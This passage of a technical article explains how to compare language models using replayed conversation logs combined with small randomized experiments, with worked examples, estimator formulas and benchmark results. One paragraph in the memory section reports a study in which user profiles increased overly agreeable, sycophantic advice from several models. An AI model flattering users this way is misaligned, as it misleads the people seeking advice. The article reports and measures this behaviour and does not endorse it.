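4. Check whether the simulation reproduces the difference between the two models' conversations.

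The last check matters most for a comparison because a simulator could be wrong about both models by the same amount and still get the difference between them right, or match one model perfectly and fail to respond to the other.

### Behaviors too rare to sample

Replay can only find what happens in the responses it generates. OpenAI does not expect its current version to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have only about a 10% chance of containing a single case. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the analyst needs roughly

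$$n \approx \frac{3}{\theta}$$

responses, where $\theta$ is the true rate, or 30 million in this case. Estimating the rate takes many more. The relative standard error is about one over the square root of the number of cases, so an error of 20% requires 25 of them.

Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky prefixes more heavily and then correcting for it, which applies the idea of importance weighting to contexts. Suppose a failure occurs once per million responses, and a classifier can pick out 1% of prefixes that account for 80% of failures. The failure rate among those prefixes is 80 per million. If 900,000 of a million replays use them, the analyst can expect 72 failures instead of the one expected from ordinary sampling. Multiplying the rate among risky prefixes by their 1% share of traffic gives their correct contribution to the overall rate, 0.8 per million.

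The remaining 100,000 replays will almost certainly contain no cases, which is compatible with a rate of up to 30 per million in the other 99% of traffic. So this design is good at finding failures and comparing two models on risky prefixes, but it can't show that the total rate is low. A uniform sample of a million with one case would lower the upper limit to about 5 per million. The analyst has to decide in advance whether it matters more to find and compare failures or to limit the total rate. Neither design helps if the failure depends on a tool or ability that the old model lacked, because no prefix in the old model's log will require it.

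## Combining replay with a small randomized experiment

Replay works well for behaviors that a grader can find in the text of a response. Other outcomes also depend on the user, such as whether a reader finds a summary useful or whether a suggested patch solves a developer's problem. Replay can produce the summary that model B would have written, but the user never saw it, so their rating of it is unknown. The ratings in the log come from people who chose the model they rated.

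Suppose that half of users are lenient raters and half are strict, and that models answer a certain common request either briefly or in detail. Users rate the responses as useful at these rates:

| | Lenient users | Strict users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief response | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Detailed response | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Model A gives a detailed response 30% of the time and model B 80% of the time. If everyone used A, 63% of ratings would be positive, compared with 68% if everyone used B. But 80% of lenient users choose A and 80% of strict users choose B, so in the log 75% of A's ratings are positive and only 56% of B's. The log doesn't record which users are lenient.

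A bigger log would give a more precise estimate of this false 19-point gap, but it would not shrink the gap. Kallus, Puli and Shalit note in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (2018) that the bias from a hidden confounder can remain even with infinitely many observations.

Scoring replayed responses with the log's ratings doesn't solve the problem either. Most brief responses in the log came from A and went to lenient users, so 66.7% of brief responses have positive ratings, compared with 64.5% of detailed ones, even though both types of user prefer detail. Applying these scores to the replayed responses gives 66% for A and 65% for B, which is still the wrong order.

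### Replay for the responses, an experiment for the ratings

Jin and Syrgkanis solve this by adding a randomized experiment, which is small because random assignment disrupts people's work. The experiment shows how users react to responses, and replay shows which responses each model writes.

Their causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, has five variables: the context *X*, the user's unrecorded traits *U*, the model *A*, the response *M* and the outcome *Y*. Context and traits affect which model the user picks. The response depends on the context, the model and the model's randomness. Context, response and traits affect the outcome. The graph has no arrow from traits to response, because a model reacts only to its input. It also has no arrow from model to outcome, so the model can affect the outcome only through the text it writes.

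The method depends on five assumptions:

- In the experiment, the choice of model is random.
- Replay draws responses from the same distribution as the live product, and any response it might draw could also have appeared in the experiment.
- A user with given traits reacts to a given response in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a full release.
- Once the context and the model are fixed, the user's unrecorded traits have no influence on the response. This limits the method to a single response from a model that keeps no hidden record of the user.
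- The contexts in the experiment come from the population that the analyst wants to describe.

Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average outcome in the experiment when the context is *x* and the response is *m*. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that

$$q(x,a) = E_{M \sim \text{replay}(x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big], \qquad \mu(a) = E_X\big[q(X,a)\big]$$

As in the opening section, $q(x,a)$ is the value of model *a* in one context and $\mu(a)$ is its average value if everyone used it. The proof has four steps:

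1. Random assignment makes the users of each model alike, so $P(u \mid x,a) = P(u \mid x)$. Traits don't affect the response once the context and model are fixed, so $P(u \mid x,a,m) = P(u \mid x)$ as well. The people who received any particular response are therefore a fair sample of everyone with that context. In the example, half of those who received a brief response are lenient, and the experiment finds the correct 60%. In the log, two thirds of them were lenient.
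2. Users react to the same response in the same way after a full release, so $r^*$ also gives the average outcome there. The 60% and 70% would still apply if everyone used B.
3. Replay supplies the mix of responses that each model writes. Averaging over that mix gives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70% = 63% for A and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68% for B.
4. Averaging over contexts gives $\mu(a)$. If this request makes up half of the traffic and 80% of ratings are positive for both models on the rest, the averages are 71.5% and 74%.

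The proof never uses the log, so it doesn't matter how strongly users' traits affected their choice of model there.

An analyst could also compare the experiment's two arms directly, which requires neither replay nor any assumption about how responses arise. Replay can make the comparison more precise. With 100 users per arm, the direct comparison has a standard error of 6.7 points, which is larger than the true gap of 5. Under the theorem, the analyst can pool ratings across the two models, giving about 90 ratings of brief responses and 110 of detailed ones. If the analyst already knows from replay how often each model gives detail, the standard error falls to 3.4 points, about the same as in a direct comparison with four times as many users.

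That gain depends on "brief" and "detailed" capturing everything about a response that affects its rating. If A's brief responses were also ruder than B's, pooling their ratings would make A look better than it is and B look worse.

Economists use a similar formula, the surrogate index, to predict long-term effects from short-term results. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) describes combining one dataset that links a treatment to a short-term result with another that links that result to the long-term outcome. Here replay links the model to the response, and the experiment links the response to the rating. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives two conditions for the ordinary surrogate index. The treatment must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term result, and no hidden factor may affect both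 that result and the long-term outcome. These conditions correspond to the two missing arrows in the graph.

### Six ways to use the log

Real responses don't come in two kinds. Each text is unique, so the analyst has to train a scoring model that predicts the outcome from the context and the response. A few hundred randomized ratings may be too few for that, and the log may hold many thousands of biased but informative ones. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of training the scoring model:

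| Method | Role of the log | Role of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | None | Training data for the scoring model |
| Log only | Training data for the scoring model | None |
| Representation | Source of a compressed description of each response | Training data for a scoring model that uses this description |
| Grounding | Training data for a first scoring model | Training data for a correction |
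| Pooling | Training data with weight λ | Training data with weight 1 − λ, and the basis for choosing λ |
| Residual pooling | Training data for a first scoring model and, with weight λ, for a correction | Training data for the correction with weight 1 − λ, and the basis for choosing λ |

The representation method uses extra labels in the log, such as ratings of particular qualities, to find the features of a response that matter. In one test it reduced 262,144 text features to 20 numbers, which are much easier to handle in a small experiment. The method works badly if those numbers leave out something that affects the outcome. *Combining Observational and Randomized Data for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2022) proposed a related two-step method that relies on structure the two kinds of data share.

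Grounding comes from Kallus and colleagues. They write the true effect of a treatment on people with features *x* as

$$\tau(x) = \omega(x) + \eta(x)$$

Here $\omega$ is the effect seen in the log and $\eta$ is the correction for hidden confounding. The log can support a complicated estimate of $\omega$. They assume that $\eta$ has a simple form, such as a straight line, so that the analyst can estimate it from a small experiment and apply it to people unlike those in the experiment. In the rating example, which applies the idea to scores rather than effects, the corrections are −6.7 points for brief responses and +5.5 for detailed ones. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the best possible correction of this kind never makes the log's scoring model worse, but a correction estimated from 20 ratings can make it worse.

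Pooling comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. For a simple average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\bar Y_{\text{exp}} + \lambda\,\bar Y_{\text{log}}$$

To choose λ by cross-validation, the analyst sets aside part of the experiment's data, computes the estimate from the rest using different values of λ, and picks the value that best predicts the data set aside. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known study of a job-training program. The experiment found that training raised earnings by about $1,800. Replacing the randomized control group with people from a general survey made training appear to lower earnings by $15,200. Cross-validation gave the survey a weight at or near zero, but when the analysis adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, the survey's weight averaged 0.77.

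How much pooling helps depends on the size of the experiment. If the log is so large that only its bias *b* matters, and the experimental average has variance *v*, the best weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{v}{v + b^2}$$

In the example, the experiment has 110 ratings of detailed responses, and their average has a standard error of 4.4 points. The log's average is 5.5 points too low. The best weight on the log's average is 0.39, which reduces the typical error from 4.4 to 3.4 points. With 1,100 ratings, the best weight is 0.06 and the error falls only from 1.38 to 1.34 points. These figures are optimistic because a real analyst doesn't know *b* and has to choose λ from noisy data.

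Statisticians have proposed other ways to combine the two sources. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) describes an earlier method that moves an experiment's subgroup estimates toward those from observational data, and is guaranteed to reduce expected error compared with the experiment alone. The method in *Adaptive Combination of Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (Cheng, 2021) gives most of the weight to the randomized estimate when it detects bias in the observational one.

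Methods that combine logged and experimental data still need the experimental data. Yang and colleagues show, for simple averages, that if a method stays reliable however biased the log is, its error can't shrink faster than the experiment's own error as the experiment grows, even if the log happens to be unbiased. According to *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (2021), an estimate can adapt to an unknown bias almost as well as theory allows, but a confidence interval generally can't without some knowledge of how large the bias might be. An analyst who reports a pooled estimate should therefore also report the experiment's own estimate and interval.

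### Tests on summaries and code

Jin and Syrgkanis compared the six methods on real model outputs but simulated the logs and experiments. For the first benchmark, they had 20 models each summarize the same 48 difficult news articles and stored the summaries. Sixteen of the models were differently prompted versions of two Gemma 3 models, and the other four were simple programs that extract text from the article. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of user weighted these scores differently. User type affected which model people chose in the simulated log, whereas each model was equally likely to be used in the simulated experiment.

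Each method then had to recommend a model for every article in a test set. The researchers measured regret, the average shortfall from the best available summary on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[\max_a q(x,a) - q\big(x,\hat a(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat a(x)$ is the recommended model and *n* is the number of test articles. They varied the strength of confounding, the amount of data and the formula for the users' ratings, which gave 48 settings:

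| Method | Average rank | Regret above the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| Log only | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounding | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| Residual pooling | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation | 5.62 | 77.6% |

Pooling did best overall, but its advantage depended on how many randomized labels were available. With the simpler of the two rating formulas, the regrets were:

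| Method | 2,000 logged records, 20 labels | 2,000 records, 200 labels | 20,000 records, 20 labels | 20,000 records, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |

With 20 labels, the experiment averaged only one rating per model, and pooling it with the log was clearly more useful than using it alone. With 200 labels, the experiment alone was slightly better. But when the log had 2,000 records, pooling had the same regret as the log alone, so its success there came from the log. Confounding apparently did little damage to recommendations in this benchmark, but a real log might be much more misleading.

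The table also shows roughly how noisy the results are. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its regret with 20 labels should be the same for both log sizes, but it was 0.0170 with one and 0.0140 with the other. Each simulated run had only about 10 test articles, so small differences between methods mean little, even averaged over 30 runs.

The best method also changed with the rating formula. With a steeper formula that rewarded mainly near-perfect summaries, the experiment-only method had an average regret of 0.0376, compared with 0.0423 for pooling.

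Regret measures recommendations for individual articles, whereas a comparison of two models usually needs the average value of each. The ranking of methods was very different for that purpose. With 20,000 logged records and between 100 and 800 randomized labels, the typical errors in the models' average values were:

| Method | Replay formula | With doubly robust correction |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 0.020 | 0.056 |
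| Log only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Pooling | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

The representation method was the worst at recommending models but the best at estimating their averages. The doubly robust correction adds each model's average prediction error in the experiment to that model's estimate. It helped the log-only method, which was biased, but nearly doubled the error of the experiment-only method, because each model had so few randomized ratings that the correction was noisy.

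The second benchmark used stored patches for real software problems. The researchers combined whether a patch fixed the problem and how tidy it was into one rating, judging tidiness by the patch's size, location and focus on the issue. They then varied the weight on a successful fix. When only tidiness counted, the representation method's regret was 0.0039 lower than the better of pooling and the log alone. At a weight of 0.25 they were practically tied, and at full weight its regret was 0.0415 higher.

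The reversal occurred because the compressed description came from statistics about the patches. These statistics explained 35% of the variation in ratings when only tidiness counted, but 8% when a successful fix had full weight. A small, well-placed patch can still fail to work. An analyst should therefore check that a compressed description predicts the outcome of interest before relying on it.

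Neither benchmark tests whether the theorem's assumptions hold in practice, because the researchers built the logs and experiments themselves. Jin and Syrgkanis say a live randomized test should still confirm any deployment decision.

### Memory, personas and custom instructions

In a real product, unrecorded user traits can reach the model through its memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of them without a user request, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. If the analyst's records leave these entries out, the graph needs an arrow from the user's traits to the response, and the first step of the proof fails.

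Information about the user can change a model's behavior substantially. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and had models give personal advice with and without profiles drawn from those conversations. The profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1. *OP-Bench* (2026) also found more deferential and agreeable language with memory switched on, across users with varied backgrounds.

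Missing memories can bias the method even when the experiment assigns models perfectly at random. Suppose memories lead both models to give detailed responses to 80% of strict users and 30% of lenient ones. In the experiment, 71% of brief responses would get positive ratings and only 61% of detailed ones, although every user prefers detail. The method would give a higher score to whichever model writes more briefly. A direct comparison of the arms would still be correct, because it doesn't depend on who received which response.

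Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that ChatGPT now updates its memories over time, so replaying an old message with today's memory would give the model a different input. The remedy is to record the memory, custom instructions and any persona as the model received them with the original message.

### Speed and model names

A model's response speed can also affect its ratings, separately from its text. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people rated responses as less thoughtful when they arrived after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). But *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that people considered slower virtual characters less competent and less engaging. Either effect would mean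 that identical text gets different ratings depending on which model wrote it.

A visible model name could have a similar effect. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false names changed preference scores by up to 50 percentage points. The raters were language models, and people may react less strongly. To compare the text alone, the analyst can hide the names and delay the faster model's responses. If the analyst also wants to compare speed and branding, a direct comparison of the arms includes their effects, but the replay formula may not.

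Kallus and colleagues point out that their method fails if knowing about the study changes how participants react to the same treatment. Similarly, a user who loses a favorite model in an experiment might rate every response more harshly for a while.

### Conversations of several turns

The theorem doesn't cover whole conversations, because the user's reply to the first response depends on their traits, and the next response depends on that reply. A strict user may complain, and the model may then apologize and add detail. If *M* stands for the whole conversation, the user's traits affect it directly, even if the analyst recorded the opening context completely. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to much ordinary use, since even WildChat's mostly short conversations average 2.5 turns, according to Jain and colleagues.

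Simulating the user's replies would replace this problem with another, because errors in a simulated user accumulate as the conversation continues (*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, 2021).

The method can still estimate the value of a single response within a conversation if the experiment randomizes the model for that turn and the user rates that response. The analyst needs an ordinary A/B test to measure the outcome of a whole conversation, such as whether the user eventually solved the problem.
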